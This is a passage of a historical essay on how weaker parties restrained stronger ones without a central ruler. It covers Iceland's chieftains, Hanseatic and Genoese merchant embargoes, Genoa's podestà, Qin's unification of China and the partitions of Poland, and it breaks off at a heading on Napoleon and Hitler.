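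Antonsson describes the three men who held all the chieftaincies in the late 1250s as beholden to King Hákon, but according to Jakobsson, the lords of the west and the east in 1258, Hrafn Oddsson and Þorvarðr, were not royal retainers. Hákon made Gizurr an earl. When Gizurr was slow to bring the country under the king's rule, Hákon won over Hrafn by appointing him lord of Borgarfjörðr. Two northern districts had already acknowledged the king in 1256. The rest of the north, the west and part of the south followed in 1262. Hákon died in 1263, before he could rule the whole island, and the remaining districts had submitted by 1264.

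### Why no chieftain won

No Norwegian army conquered Iceland, and Norwegian pressure explains the end of the process better than its beginning. Snorri and Sturla both sought the king's backing, but Antonsson finds no serious, concerted attempt to bring Iceland under the crown until after they were dead. By then the leading families had been accumulating chieftaincies for generations. King Hákon depended on Icelanders to carry out his decisions, and he repeatedly picked men who failed. His great advantage was that he could keep trying by replacing the agents he lost, while each chieftain risked his own life in every campaign.

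Friedman, in the article that praised Iceland's competing enforcers, said the immediate causes of the breakdown were the concentration of wealth, and therefore of power, and the arrival of kingship as a foreign ideology. He did not try to explain what lay behind them. The order of events supports him on both points, although concentration came first. Guðmundr made himself lord of Eyjafjörðr without any royal title. By the 1230s Sturla was fighting to rule all of Iceland, which earlier chieftains had not fought over. Arbitrators could settle a feud over a wound or an inheritance by fixing a sum that both sides could bear, but they had no comparable way to divide the rule of a country between two men who each wanted all of it.

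Durrenberger gives an economic explanation. Iceland had ranks and unequal property but no state to guarantee either, so a man owned only what he could defend. In the early period, rich men worked their land with slaves, who consumed nearly as much as they produced, so extra land was worth little. From about the year 1000, people without enough land began to hire themselves out. Landowners did not have to feed these workers all year, so large estates became profitable. As owners expanded their estates, their claims to land conflicted. Each chieftain needed overwhelming force to defend his claims, and on an island he could gain it only at the expense of the others. Durrenberger concludes that no balance of power could last, and that the chieftains finally gave up their independence to keep their rank.

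This explains why a chieftain could not safely stop expanding, but the dates do not fit well. If wage labour became common from about 1000, large wars should have come well before the 1220s. The delay would be shorter if slavery lasted into the twelfth century, as *From Slaveholders to Landowners* argues. Vésteinsson points out that there is no evidence about landownership before the last decades of the twelfth century, so the growth of estates is also hard to check.

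Jakobsson asks why families that had gained so much in less than thirty years did not settle down to enjoy it. He suggests that their lordships were unstable because they had no tradition behind them and were not recognized in law. A chieftaincy was still private property. A lord who controlled several might legally own only one and run the others on behalf of their owners, who could presumably transfer their support to a rival. When a lord died, his heirs could not point to any rule that gave them the whole territory. The wars fit this explanation well. The Sturlungs fell out over possession of a single chieftaincy, and the killing of 1258 arose from rival claims to a district whose lord had died abroad. Legal recognition would not have guaranteed peace, since Skúli rebelled against Hákon even though Hákon was a lawful king.

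Jakobsson's explanation best accounts for the fighting among the winners, but it explains less about how they had become so powerful. Vésteinsson's church farms and open plains explain that more convincingly than tithe income does, because they help to account for both the slow pace of the change and its early start in the south. The concentration of power itself led to the appeal to Norway, because the wars had removed everyone else who could have judged between the last few rivals.

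### Why farmers stayed with the lords, and why some accepted the king

Each merger made it harder for farmers to stop the new lords by leaving them, because a farmer could normally choose only among the chieftains in his own quarter. The east had nine chieftaincies. Two families seem to have held them in the twelfth century, and after 1220 a single family, the Svínfellingar, held them all. An eastern farmer who disliked his lord could then turn only to the lord's relatives. This was occasionally a real choice, as in the 1250s, when two brothers from the family competed for the east, each with allies in a different faction.

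Farmers could hardly do without a lord. Durrenberger explains that a farmer who refused to support his chieftain could lose his land and livestock to that chieftain or to another. A farmer who did support his chieftain had to supply food and leave his work to go on expeditions in which he might die, and he could still lose his farm if the chieftain abandoned him or changed allies. Retinues added to the burden because they ate without producing anything. Some chieftains also forced men to join expeditions.

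Farmers sometimes resisted together, with some success. In Borgarfjörðr they were unwilling to follow Þorgils, the king's agent. In 1255 the man Gizurr had left in charge of Skagafjörðr took the local bishop prisoner, and opposition from the farmers there helped make him release the bishop. No lord could rule without the richer farmers, which gave them bargaining power that a poor man with a claim to a few cows did not have.

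Under the agreement of 1262–64, the Icelanders became the king's taxpaying subjects, and he guaranteed transport and trade with Norway, which the lords could not do. Iceland imported grain and timber, but Norwegian merchants had largely stopped coming because the price of Icelandic wool had fallen abroad, Norway was short of grain to sell, and the feuds made visits dangerous. Shipping was therefore a chokepoint, a resource that others need and that one party can withhold, although the trade had shrunk mainly because it was no longer profitable. The surviving copies of the agreement date from the fifteenth century, so some of its terms may be later than the 1260s.

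Farmers did not welcome the tax, and even Gizurr was reluctant to raise it with them. But they were already paying tolls and risking their lives for lords who might be dead within a year. One distant ruler may have seemed less of a burden than several nearby ones who were at war. The leading local families had another reason to accept the king. Many of them had begun to mediate in the 1250s instead of taking sides. Unlike the five great chieftain families, they kept their main estates, and several did well in the king's service.

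New law codes in the 1270s and in 1281 outlawed almost all private lawsuits and feuds and gave royal officials the job of prosecuting offenders and carrying out sentences. When the Icelanders renewed the agreement in 1302, they demanded that these officials come from the old chieftain families. Farmers who had lost cattle could now complain to an official, though he was likely to belong to a family that had once taken tolls from farmers.

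## How medieval merchants and city clans restrained stronger parties, 1050 to 1400

A medieval merchant in a foreign port had no kin or followers nearby to fight for him, which made him weaker than most Icelandic farmers. But he could take his next cargo elsewhere. Around 1050 the Muslim ruler of Sicily began charging a group of Jewish traders, the Maghribis, a 10 percent tariff instead of the 5 percent that Islamic law specified. They sent their goods to Tunisia instead, and after a year the ruler dropped the extra tariff.

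The economic historian Avner Greif recounts the episode in *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*, which restates a model from *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement* (Greif, Milgrom and Weingast, 1994). The 1994 paper argues that merchant guilds, associations of traders from one town or region, emerged because they helped rulers as well as merchants. A ruler strong enough to protect foreign merchants was also strong enough to rob them, so they had little reason to trust his promise of safety alone. If a guild could punish him for breaking it, more merchants would trust him, come to trade and pay his taxes.

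### Why one merchant's threat fails

Merchants could seldom punish a ruler by force, because town walls gave defenders the advantage and attacks on distant ports were expensive. They could instead refuse to return, and the ruler would lose their future taxes. In the model, a single merchant's refusal is a serious threat while trade is small, but not once trade has grown.

Suppose n merchants visit a city and each trades goods worth 200 − n marks a year. Newcomers take some business from the others, so total trade, n(200 − n), peaks at 10,000 marks with 100 merchants. The city collects 6 percent of this trade in tax and spends 5 percent on guards and other protection, which leaves it a profit of 1 percent. Its discount factor is 0.9, so an income of 1 mark a year, starting next year, is worth 9 marks today.

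With only 10 merchants, each trades 190 marks. The city could save 9.5 marks by leaving one of them unprotected, but if he never came back, total trade would fall by 181 marks and the city would lose 1.81 marks a year. That loss is worth about 16 marks today, so the city does better to protect him. With 100 merchants, each trades 100 marks, and leaving one unprotected saves 5. If he never comes back, the others take over almost all of his business, so total trade falls by only 1 mark and the city's loss is worth 0.09 marks today. Even if three friends leave with him, the loss is worth only 1.44 marks. The city can therefore profit by cheating a few merchants while keeping the rest.

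The calculation changes if all 100 merchants stay away whenever the city cheats any of them. The city then loses its entire profit of 100 marks a year, worth 900 today, whereas neglecting every merchant would save it only 500. If c is the cost of protection and τ the tax, both as shares of the value traded, and δ is the discount factor, a complete and permanent embargo deters cheating when

c ≤ [δ/(1 − δ)](τ − c).

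In the example, 0.05 is less than 9 × 0.01. Hadfield and Weingast's two-buyer boycott depends on the same comparison, except that the buyers stay away for only one period.

The merchants also needed to know when to stay away. News travelled slowly, and agreements were often so vague that a merchant in another town could doubt the ruler had broken one. A guild's officers could coordinate the merchants by hearing complaints and announcing when an embargo began and ended. In 1261, merchants from five towns who bought English wool agreed to stop trading with any seller who cheated one of them and would not make amends. They chose one man in each town to judge the complaints.

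### Why members break ranks

An embargo makes it more profitable to trade with the offending city, because the merchants who stay face less competition and the city has more to lose by cheating them. In the example, the city has a reason to protect each merchant individually as long as no more than about 60 trade there. With 60, each trades 140 marks instead of 100. If the city cheats 40 merchants and the other 60 ignore the embargo, it saves 200 marks and loses 16 marks a year, which has a present value of 144 marks. The city therefore gains 56 marks by cheating, whereas a complete embargo would have caused it a heavy loss.

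Greif and colleagues conclude that guilds sometimes had to force their members to take part. Many could, because they controlled valuable trading rights at home and could take them away from a member who disobeyed. Some Italian cities acted as guilds themselves. Genoa declared an embargo on Tabriz, in Persia, after the ruler there confiscated the goods of many Genoese traders in 1340. Three years later a Genoese merchant, Tommaso Gentile, fell ill on his way to China and went home through Tabriz. His father had to justify the route to Genoa's board of overseas trade, which acquitted Gentile because he had carried no merchandise.

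That embargo made the ruler agree to terms but did not make the merchants safe. In 1344 he promised compensation and good treatment, so the Genoese lifted the embargo and returned in large numbers. He broke his promise, and attackers killed many of the traders and caused material losses of 200,000 lire. The merchants could put pressure on the ruler by staying away, and they gave up much of that power when they returned with their goods.

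Von der Fehr and Harbord (2018), in *On the Enforcement of Trade Embargoes by the Merchant Guilds*, dispute that guilds had to coerce members into obeying embargoes. They argue that guilds almost never expelled anyone for breaking one, and that an expelled merchant could keep trading as the guild's competitor. They think members obeyed because guilds habitually demanded compensation. A city could end an embargo by compensating the victims, after which the whole guild would return. The city therefore had no lasting need for the few merchants who had broken the embargo, and could gain by robbing them. Merchants who foresaw this would stay away without being forced.

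### The embargoes against Bruges

The best-documented test is the long quarrel between Bruges, the main market for Flemish cloth, and the German Hansa, an association of merchant guilds from about 70 core towns in northern Germany, the Low Countries and the Baltic. Bruges repeatedly broke the trading privileges that Hanseatic merchants had held there since 1252. A few hundred merchants could not have fought a city of up to 40,000 people.

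In 1280 the Germans and most of the other foreign merchants moved their trade from Bruges to nearby Aardenburg. After two years of negotiation they reached a new agreement and returned, but Bruges kept ignoring the Germans' rights while it respected those of the Italians and Spaniards. Greif attributes the difference to how well each group could discipline its own merchants. The Germans' office in Bruges, the Kontor, had authority only over merchants who were in the city, so it could not stop others at home from coming to take their place.

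The towns themselves began to enforce that discipline in 1284, after Norwegians plundered a German ship. The towns stopped exports of grain, flour, vegetables and beer to Norway and posted ships in the Danish straits to catch smugglers. The resulting famine forced the Norwegians to make amends. When Bremen refused to take part, the other towns shut its merchants out of every Kontor. From 1307 to 1309 the German merchants left Bruges again, this time without the other foreigners, and the city gave in. It respected the new charters, and Flemish trade grew for the next fifty years.

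The next big embargo followed a dispute over German merchants' losses in Flanders during the war between England and France. In 1356 the Hansa held its first general assembly, which took control of the Kontor, and in 1358 it stopped trade with Flanders. Bruges tried to split the coalition by offering privileges to individual towns. Cologne, a Hansa member, refused, but Kampen, a non-member, accepted. Museumsfernsehen's *Proclamation of the Trade Boycott of Flanders* reports that grain grew scarce in Bruges and that the Flemish accepted almost all of the Hansa's demands by the summer of 1360.

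The Hanseatic towns were less united in later embargoes. In 1388 the Prussian towns refused to join one, obtained special concessions and traded in Flanders throughout, and the Hansa did not punish them. The embargo still ended with Hanseatic privileges restored, and in 1392 Bruges paid 11,100 pounds for confiscated German goods. Cologne and the Prussian towns openly defied another embargo that began in 1451, and the merchants returned in 1457 having gained little. The Hansa never tried another embargo against Flanders. Zoomer's *To his utter undoing in this world* likewise finds that members' conflicting interests made it harder to defend Hanseatic privileges in both Bruges and London.

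Neither account of discipline fits this record well. Expulsion was a weak threat, since Bremen's merchants traded successfully outside the Hansa for 74 years before the town applied to return. Yet if von der Fehr and Harbord were right, Flanders would have robbed the Prussians in 1388, but it rewarded them instead. Towns seem to have joined embargoes when it suited them. An embargo could succeed without all of them because the Hansa controlled a chokepoint. Smugglers from Hanseatic and other towns weakened even the 1358 embargo, but a city that depended on imported grain could go hungry long before its trade stopped completely.

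The merchants also needed a place to move to that Bruges could not close to them. The count of Flanders supported their moves to Aardenburg, and in 1358 the ruler of Holland offered them attractive terms at Dordrecht. By the 1450s such places were harder to find, because Philip the Good, duke of Burgundy, ruled Bruges and had brought much of the region under his rule. When the Hansa moved its Kontor to Utrecht, he occupied the city.

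### How much the merchants owed to rulers

The role of counts and dukes in these moves supports part of a broader criticism by Ogilvie (2014) in *The Economics of Guilds*. She argues that guilds existed mainly to secure monopolies for their members, and paid rulers to grant and enforce those monopolies. In her view, public authorities provided most of the security that trade needed. Merchants without a guild easily obtained guarantees of safety, and guild members often sought extra guarantees as individuals.

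Ogilvie's best example is the fairs of Champagne, in northern France, which drew merchants from across Europe. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, used the same fairs to explain how private judges could enforce commercial law before the rise of the state, by making traders' reputations matter even among people who seldom met. Ogilvie relies on a 2012 study she wrote with Jeremy Edwards. In 1148 the ruler of Champagne declared that attacks on merchants travelling to the fairs threatened "nothing less than the ruin of my fairs". He and his successors used highway police, diplomatic penalties and soldiers to protect all visitors, whether or not they belonged to a guild. If this account is right, the fairs are poor evidence for order without a central enforcer, though they show that a ruler may restrain himself because he wants trade.

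Guilds also made trade more dangerous for outsiders. In 1162 about 1,000 Pisan merchants in Constantinople attacked the 300-strong Genoese guild there, and the fighting lasted two days. Such rivalry made joint embargoes unlikely. When the Pisans stopped trading with Sicily in 1137 because its ruler had confiscated goods, the Genoese and Venetians kept trading there (Dessi and Ogilvie 2003, *Social Capital and Collusion*).

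Dessi and Ogilvie also explain why rulers would want guilds even if nobody needed protection from the ruler. A ruler could not tell how much local trade was worth, so a tax collector could keep money for himself by claiming a bad year. The ruler would have preferred to sell the right to collect the tax in advance, but collectors were usually too poor to buy it. A group of merchants could pool enough money to pay the ruler a fixed sum in return for a monopoly and exemption from other taxes. This explanation fits the fact that most merchant guilds were local and never traded abroad.

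Greif argues that rulers would have gained nothing by letting foreign merchants organise if guilds only shifted profits from rulers to merchants, and that trade expanded after such agreements. In 1161 Genoa signed a fifteen-year security agreement with the ruler of North Africa. Customs duties fell only slightly, but Genoese trade there rose from at most 500 lire a year to 1,057. This is good evidence that merchants valued security, but weak evidence that the threat of embargo restrained rulers, because Greif attributes the ruler's good faith to a political alliance with Genoa.

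Ogilvie's evidence refutes the idea that merchants made trade safe without rulers. It is much weaker evidence against the narrower claim that an organised group could punish a particular city that broke its word, as Bruges did several times. Greif and Ogilvie also agree that the Hansa went on to restrict competition. Greif says that it crushed competing groups of traders once it had secured its members' rights. Ogilvie reports that after the Hansa won exclusive rights over the Skåne fairs in Scandinavia in 1370, fewer English and Dutch merchants came and the fairs shrank. The discipline that let the Hansa restrain a stronger city also let it exclude weaker competitors, who had no comparable coalition.

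### Genoa's armed clans

Merchants from Genoa, in north-western Italy, could leave a foreign port that mistreated them, but at home they had to live with two noble clans, the Manecianos and the Carmadinos, each a threat to the other. Greif analyses the clans' rivalry in *Building a State*. Shortly after 1096 the Genoese formed a commune, a sworn association under elected consuls, which could coordinate the clans but not compel them. Peace lasted until 1154, but by 1143 the clans were already spending heavily on walls and towers to protect themselves from each other.

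Greif explains this as mutual deterrence. The clans earned money from joint pirate raids and from trading privileges, such as lower customs duties. Foreign rulers granted these privileges in return for Genoa's naval support or neutrality. A clan that seized the city would keep all the income from the privileges but lose its partner in piracy. Each new privilege therefore made an attack more tempting, and both clans had to spend more on defence. At some point the extra arms cost a clan more than its share of a new privilege was worth, so it stopped helping to win more privileges.

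Pisa had at most 60 percent of Genoa's population, but by 1154 it held trading privileges from Byzantium to Spain, while Genoa had far fewer. A single Pisan clan, the Visconti, held about two-thirds of the city's known leadership posts and did not have to worry about a rival. Two cities can't prove the theory, but they show that domination by one clan can be good for trade, and that a balance of power between clans can keep the peace while considerably limiting trade.

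An outside threat temporarily led Genoa's two clans to cooperate. In 1154 Emperor Frederick Barbarossa led an army into Italy to restore his control over its northern cities. Neither clan could gain much by seizing a city that the emperor might then take from it, so they shared the consulate again and won privileges in all the main trading centres of the Mediterranean. In 1164 civil war in Germany kept the emperor away, and Genoa was now much richer and so more worth seizing. The clans fought each other from 1164 to 1169 and again from 1189 to 1194.

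### An arbiter too weak to take over

In 1194 Barbarossa's son, Henry VI, demanded Genoese ships for an attack on Sicily. The Carmadinos refused to cooperate under the existing system and threatened to set up a commune of their own. The emperor's agent proposed that an imperial official, called a *podestà*, govern the city, and both clans agreed. When the podestà died during the campaign, the Genoese chose his successor without asking Henry, who threatened to treat them as rebels. They defied him and kept the office under their own control, so they still had an outsider to judge between them but no longer depended on the emperor to supply one. By contrast, Icelanders in a similar deadlock asked a king to judge between their last great chieftains, and the king became their ruler.

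The podestà came from another city with his own soldiers and served as Genoa's judge, administrator and military commander, usually for one year. Historians disagree about why this brought peace among the clans. Vito Vitale thought the podestà was merely a professional administrator and the clans kept the peace because they benefited from cooperation. Others credit the podestà's military strength. Greif objects that cooperation had benefited the clans under the consuls too, and that a man strong enough to impose peace on everyone could have made himself dictator.

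In his own explanation, the podestà mattered because he could decide a fight between clans, even though he was weaker than either. Suppose each clan has 100 men, the podestà has 30, and the larger force always wins. If one clan attacks, the podestà and the other clan oppose it with 130 men, so it does better not to attack. The podestà cannot seize the city himself, because he would face 200. A clan cannot easily buy his help either. It might promise him a fortune for destroying its rival, but afterwards its 100 men would face only his 30, and it would pay him no more than it would cost to get rid of him. He does better to refuse as long as his salary is higher than that.

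The attacked clan also has to fight. The podestà would lose if he fought the attacker alone, so he helps only a clan that defends itself, and the clan defends itself to keep his help. The balance fails if the clans become too unequal. A clan with 140 men could defeat the other clan and the podestà together. A podestà with 60 men could stop it, but he would also be easier to bribe, because a clan would find it harder to break its promise to pay him.

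Genoa's rules fit this reasoning closely. The podestà was paid generously, but only if no clan dominated the city when his term ended. A council with members from each district selected him, so that no clan controlled the choice. He and his close relatives could not marry, buy property, trade or socialise in Genoa. At first he also moved between quarters, so that he would not grow close to the dominant clan in any of them. When his term ended, he had to stay for fifteen days while auditors examined his conduct, and he could be fined before he left. He then had to stay away for several years. Many Italian cities hired such officials, so he also had a reputation to protect.

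Some of these rules would make sense for any hired administrator, so they do not settle Greif's disagreement with Vitale. Pisa is stronger evidence for Greif, because the title of podestà alone did little to restrain a dominant clan there. The city adopted the office in 1190, but its first podestà was a local count who served the emperor, and by 1199 the Visconti had taken control of the post. Pisa appointed outsiders only after a war between the Visconti and the count's family in 1237.

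Genoa was peaceful in 1195 for the first time in many years, and no podestà ever tried to take over the city. Its long-distance trade grew by at least 6 percent a year between 1191 and 1214, compared with 3 percent a year in the previous three decades. The podestà probably deserves only part of the credit, since trade grew even during the civil wars.

### Why the balance failed

The arrangement lasted from 1194 to 1339, though it was under strain from the end of the thirteenth century. It stopped the clans from fighting but gave them no reason to disarm. A clan that let itself weaken would have invited an attack, so each continued to fortify its houses, recruit clients and raise its sons to take revenge. Feuds from the civil wars went on, and people were killed even in churches. Some clans asked the pope for permission to build private churches because the public ones were too dangerous.

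Prosperity made order harder to maintain. By 1314 Genoa's trade was more than 46 times its 1160 level, so control of the city was worth far more, but the punishment for a failed revolt had not grown to match. Overseas trade also enriched families outside the old clans, and they formed their own armed factions. The clans responded by forming larger alliances with other families, the *alberghi*, whose members signed contracts and took a common surname. The podestà's small force had been enough to decide a contest between two evenly matched sides, but now there were more sides and their strength kept changing.

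In 1311 the Genoese submitted to the king of Germany, hoping a strong ruler would restore order. They later tried a strong ruler of their own, a *doge*. After 1339, when the podestà system had broken down, the city went through 39 revolts and civil wars in 200 years. Daily life may have been less lawless than that count suggests. Shaw (2018), in *Principles and Practice in the Civic Government of Fifteenth-Century Genoa*, finds that between 1435 and 1464 the civic government generally worked by consensus, even while rivals fought to become doge.

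Genoa's creditors found a way to protect themselves through these struggles. The city had borrowed heavily from wealthy families before Venice defeated it in 1381, and it could not repay them. It handed several sources of tax revenue to its creditors, who organised themselves as the Bank of San Giorgio. Like a merchant guild, the bank let many creditors respond together if a ruler violated the rights of any of them. Machiavelli wrote in his *Florentine Histories*, first printed in 1532, that whoever took power in Genoa had to respect the bank because it had arms, money and influence. The bank protected people who had lent the city money, but a poor Genoese with a claim against one of the clans had no such organisation behind him.

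## When coalitions of states stopped a would-be conqueror and when they did not, from antiquity to 1945

Genoa's clans could hire an outsider to keep the peace between them, but independent states have rarely had that option. If one state grew strong enough to conquer the others, only the others could stop it. Rulers in many parts of the world have faced this problem for nearly three thousand years, so relations between states provide the largest record of attempts to restrain a strong party without a sovereign. The record fits the question imperfectly, because the states often shared few rules and the weaker ones were usually defending their own survival.

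### What balance-of-power theory predicts

Balance-of-power theory predicts that coalitions will usually stop a would-be conqueror. ACOUP's *Collections* (2023), a series of essays by a historian, explains that weaker states benefit from continued competition among the strong, since a single winner could dominate or absorb them. They therefore tend to oppose whichever state looks strongest, and can do so by forming alliances or by building up their own armies and copying that state's methods. Because they act to survive, their opposition does not depend on goodwill or respect for law.

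Expansion also becomes harder as it proceeds. Armies lose strength far from home, and conquered people resist and cost money to govern. Victoria Hui, in *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (2004), argues that a determined conqueror can overcome both obstacles. The states he threatens face the same free-rider problem as the farmer's neighbours. Instead of fighting, a ruler can stay neutral, buy the conqueror off, or join him for a share of the land. Political scientists call joining the stronger side bandwagoning. Schweller, in *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994), asked whether bandwagoning is more common than balancing. Hui draws on his work to argue that it leads to more bandwagoning, because each state that joins makes the conqueror harder to resist.

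How long a coalition has to stop a conqueror depends on how much strength he gains from his conquests. Suppose the strongest of seven states has 28 units of military strength and the other six have 12 each. Together the six outweigh it by 72 to 28. If it can use everything it conquers, it has 52 units after two conquests, and the four survivors have 48. If holding conquered land takes up all the strength the land adds, the survivors are still ahead after three conquests, by 36 to 28.

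### The test outside modern Europe

Most of the evidence for balance of power theory came from Europe after 1500, where no state conquered all the rest. Nine scholars examined cases outside modern Europe in *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) and a companion book, *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007). The book's eight case studies cover the Middle East in the time of Assyria, the Greek cities and Persia, the Mediterranean during Rome's rise, ancient India, China before 221 BCE, the Americas from 1400 to 1800, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900.

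An alliance counted as balancing only if its purpose was to stop a state that might dominate the whole system. Military build-ups and imitation of the leading state also counted as balancing if they were a response to that danger. A king who joined the strongest state against a local rival was bandwagoning, however threatening the rival was. A system counted as dominated when one state had political and military control over most of it, even if some neighbours remained free.

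They found that these cases ended in domination "over and over again". Assyria came to control most of the Middle East, Rome the Mediterranean, the Maurya dynasty most of India, and Qin all the Chinese states. The Greek cities that held off Persia in the fifth century BCE are an exception, helped by the sea between them and the Persian heartland.

Kaufman and colleagues give several reasons why balancing fails. States leave the fighting to those nearest the danger. They can't be sure which state is the main threat, and a coalition that brings down the old leader may clear the way for a worse one. Copying the leader's methods should help weaker states catch up, but nobles and officials who would lose power can block the reforms. A state that learns to tax and govern conquered land gains strength from each victory, as in the example of the seven states. The economists David Levine and Salvatore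 Modica later offered a mathematical explanation of why domination is so common.

A state from outside a region's core can preserve the balance of power there or destroy it, and which it does seems to depend on whether it wants the territory. Russia and the United States, both from outside the old core of Europe, helped to stop would-be conquerors there. But *A Multilevel Spiral model of Sociocultural Evolution* (Inoue and Chase-Dunn, 2019) examines 21 occasions since the Bronze Age when the largest state in a region became much larger, and attributes 13 of them to conquest by peoples or states from outside the core. A state at the edge has the advantages of having no enemy behind it and having invested less in old ways of organising itself.

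The results depend partly on how cases are coded. Rome never controlled Parthia, its powerful eastern neighbour, so the Mediterranean looks less thoroughly dominated if Parthia is counted as part of the same system. The results also depend on whether one counts decades or final outcomes. By Hui's own chronology, the Chinese states checked one would-be conqueror after another for more than three centuries before Qin succeeded. Most of those decades would count as balance, but the final outcome would count as a failure.

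Scholars also disagree about which states the theory covers. *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (Levy and Thompson 2010) finds that states in Europe often allied against a dominant land power, but over the last five centuries they allied with the leading sea power more often than against it. Sea powers have mostly wanted access to markets, which threatens other great powers less than an army on the border does. Many defenders of the theory therefore never expected states to ally against every strong state. Part of the theory survives, but it then concerns threats to territory rather than unequal power in general.

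In *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, Nexon (2009) reviewed four books on the balance of power and found strong evidence that it is not the normal condition, as well as growing disagreement about what counts as balancing. His summary in Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* leaves room for a weak version of the theory, in which states feel pressure to balance but often fail to produce a balance. Commentators still find the stronger version useful. In *The Balance-of-Power Theory Strikes Again*, Walt (2026) applies the theory to other countries' reactions to Donald Trump's threats.

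### How Qin broke the coalitions against it

China before unification is the hardest case for the theory because balancing worked there for so long. Hui begins her account in 656 BCE, when the state of Qi led an alliance that checked Chu, the first state to seek domination. Jin checked Chu again in 632. Later Wu captured Chu's capital, overreached and fell to a neighbour. Wei sought domination next, but Qi defeated it twice in the mid-fourth century.

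Qin, in the far west, was then weaker than the other great powers and had recently lost land to Wei. From 356 BCE its rulers took reforms that other states had tried and carried them much further. They removed nobles from the administration and appointed officials on merit. They divided the country into prefectures, counties, townships and villages, so that the court could reach individual households. Every registered man received land, and the state took almost everything he produced above subsistence. It conscripted men and rewarded success in war with land, honours and servants. Soldiers who deserted or surrendered faced torture or death.

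Before the reforms, Qin had started 11 of the 161 wars involving great powers. Between 356 and 221 BCE, it started 51 of 95 such wars and won 47 of the 51. It took nearby land first, then used it as a base for the next campaign, which made it easier to fight far from home.

In the 330s and 320s BCE, diplomats began urging the other states to unite against Qin. Qin attacked 51 times but met an allied response only eight times. It defeated or dissolved five of those alliances, and the other three won without decisive results. The six other main states also fought each other in 27 of the 95 wars, and Qin often invaded while they were busy. Qin was not obviously the greatest danger, because Qi had been the leading power since 341 and Qin did not catch up until 288. Qin then turned the coalition strategy against Qi, and in 284 an alliance crushed Qi, which had been the state best able to resist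 Qin. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* describes a similar pattern in ancient systems of three powers. When one power suddenly declined, the other two had a strong incentive to race for its possessions instead of preserving it as a counterweight.

Qin also broke alliances by making separate offers to their members. In 312 BCE it faced an alliance of the two strongest states, Qi and Chu. Qin's king offered Chu's king 600 *li* of territory to leave the alliance (a *li* was about half a kilometre). Chu left, but Qin handed over only 6 *li*. Chu's furious king attacked twice and lost both times. Qi did not intervene, and Qin took 600 *li* and two cities from Chu. In 279 Qin asked Zhao for peace so that it could invade Chu without being attacked from behind. Zhao agreed, and Chu lost the western half of its territory. Qin then attacked Zhao in 262. Zhao held out for two years, until Qin bribed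 officials at Zhao's court to have their commander dismissed. Zhao suffered a crushing defeat in 260.

By 257 BC Qin held about half the territory of all the states. Even so, an alliance under a single general from Wei drove Qin's army back to the Yellow River in 247. Qin paid officials in Wei to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne. The king of Wei dismissed him, the alliance dissolved, and no later one was effective.

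This sequence makes the failure look less like simple shortsightedness. Each bargain with Qin gave a ruler land or a few years of peace, and a ruler who refused could not know whether the others would refuse too. As Qin's advantage grew, even rulers who saw the danger had less reason to resist. The philosopher Han Fei, who lived during the last decades of these wars, warned that states which kept rescuing their failing neighbours would exhaust themselves. Qin also killed defeated soldiers in large numbers, which made it hard for its rivals to recover.

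In its final campaigns, Qin invaded its rivals and used bribes to prevent a last-minute alliance. Han fell in 230 BCE, followed by Zhao, Wei, Chu, Yan and finally Qi in 221. Qin turned them into prefectures and counties, which was easier because the conquered states already had officials and tax systems. The dynasty collapsed in 206, after heavy taxes and forced labour provoked rebellions, but its successors rebuilt the empire on the same administrative foundations.

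### Why nobody unified Europe

Hui thinks Europe escaped the same fate partly because its strongest rulers governed badly. From 1494 the kings of France fought the Habsburgs for supremacy. Both sides hired mercenaries, borrowed at ruinous rates and sold public offices instead of conscripting and taxing their own populations effectively. Unpaid troops mutinied, and the buyers of offices pocketed revenue. The rivals were constantly close to bankruptcy and could seldom win decisively or profit from what they won. Europeans were also less ruthless than Qin and did not slaughter defeated armies. On this account, the weakness of the would-be conquerors did more to preserve the European balance of power than the coalitions against them.

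The historian Walter Scheidel, in *Escape from Rome* (2019), puts more weight on geography and on how power fragmented after the Roman Empire fell. Mountains, peninsulas and a long coastline divided Europe, while much of China's population lived on a large northern plain. China also bordered the steppe, and the threat from its horsemen encouraged large states to form. In Europe, kings had lost much of the Roman capacity to tax and shared power with nobles, cities and the Church.

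Hui had already answered the simpler argument that natural barriers keep states separate. Qin unified an area with mountain ranges and great rivers, which had helped separate states form there. Kaufman and colleagues likewise find no consistent effect of geography. The sea that obstructed Persia became a transport route for Rome, and city-states resisted absorption in both flat Mesopotamia and mountainous Greece.

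These objections weaken Scheidel's argument about fragmentation less, and that argument is close to Hui's own. A ruler who has to bargain with nobles and cities for money will have trouble raising an army like Qin's. The two accounts also explain different things. Hui shows step by step how Qin won, but bribes and broken promises between 356 and 221 BCE cannot explain why later dynasties kept reuniting China while nobody restored Rome's empire in western Europe. Lasting features of geography and government are more likely explanations.

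### The partitions of Poland, 1772 to 1795

A balance among great powers does not necessarily protect other states. In the eighteenth century, Prussia and Russia improved their administrations and armies, and Austria did so less thoroughly. Poland was larger than Prussia but had a small army, and a single member of its parliament could block legislation. Russia and Prussia had agreed to preserve that veto.

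In 1768 Russia went to war with the Ottoman Empire, and its victories alarmed Austria. Frederick II of Prussia proposed that Russia, Austria and Prussia all take land from Poland instead of fighting over Russia's gains, so that none would fall behind the others. In 1772 they took nearly a third of Poland's territory between them. Prussia's share included the lower Vistula, the river that carried most of Poland's grain exports, and Prussia used its control of this route to charge heavy duties.

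The Poles then did what balance-of-power theory recommends. They made a defensive alliance with Prussia in 1790, and in 1791 they adopted a constitution that abolished the veto and strengthened the government. Russia invaded the next year. Prussia refused to help, arguing that the new constitution had changed the terms of the alliance, and in 1793 it joined Russia in a second partition. After a Polish uprising failed, Russia, Prussia and Austria divided what was left in 1795, and Poland did not regain independence until 1918.

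Balance-of-power theorists call this practice compensation, and by their standard it succeeded, since the great powers avoided a war with each other and none gained a decisive lead. But the order gave Poland no protection, because the three partitioning powers had more to gain by sharing its territory than by enforcing its rights against one another, and no other state was both close enough and willing to fight for it. Poland's reforms also came too late, and when a weak state begins to recover, its neighbours have a reason to act before it becomes strong.

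### Napoleon's France and Hitler's Germany

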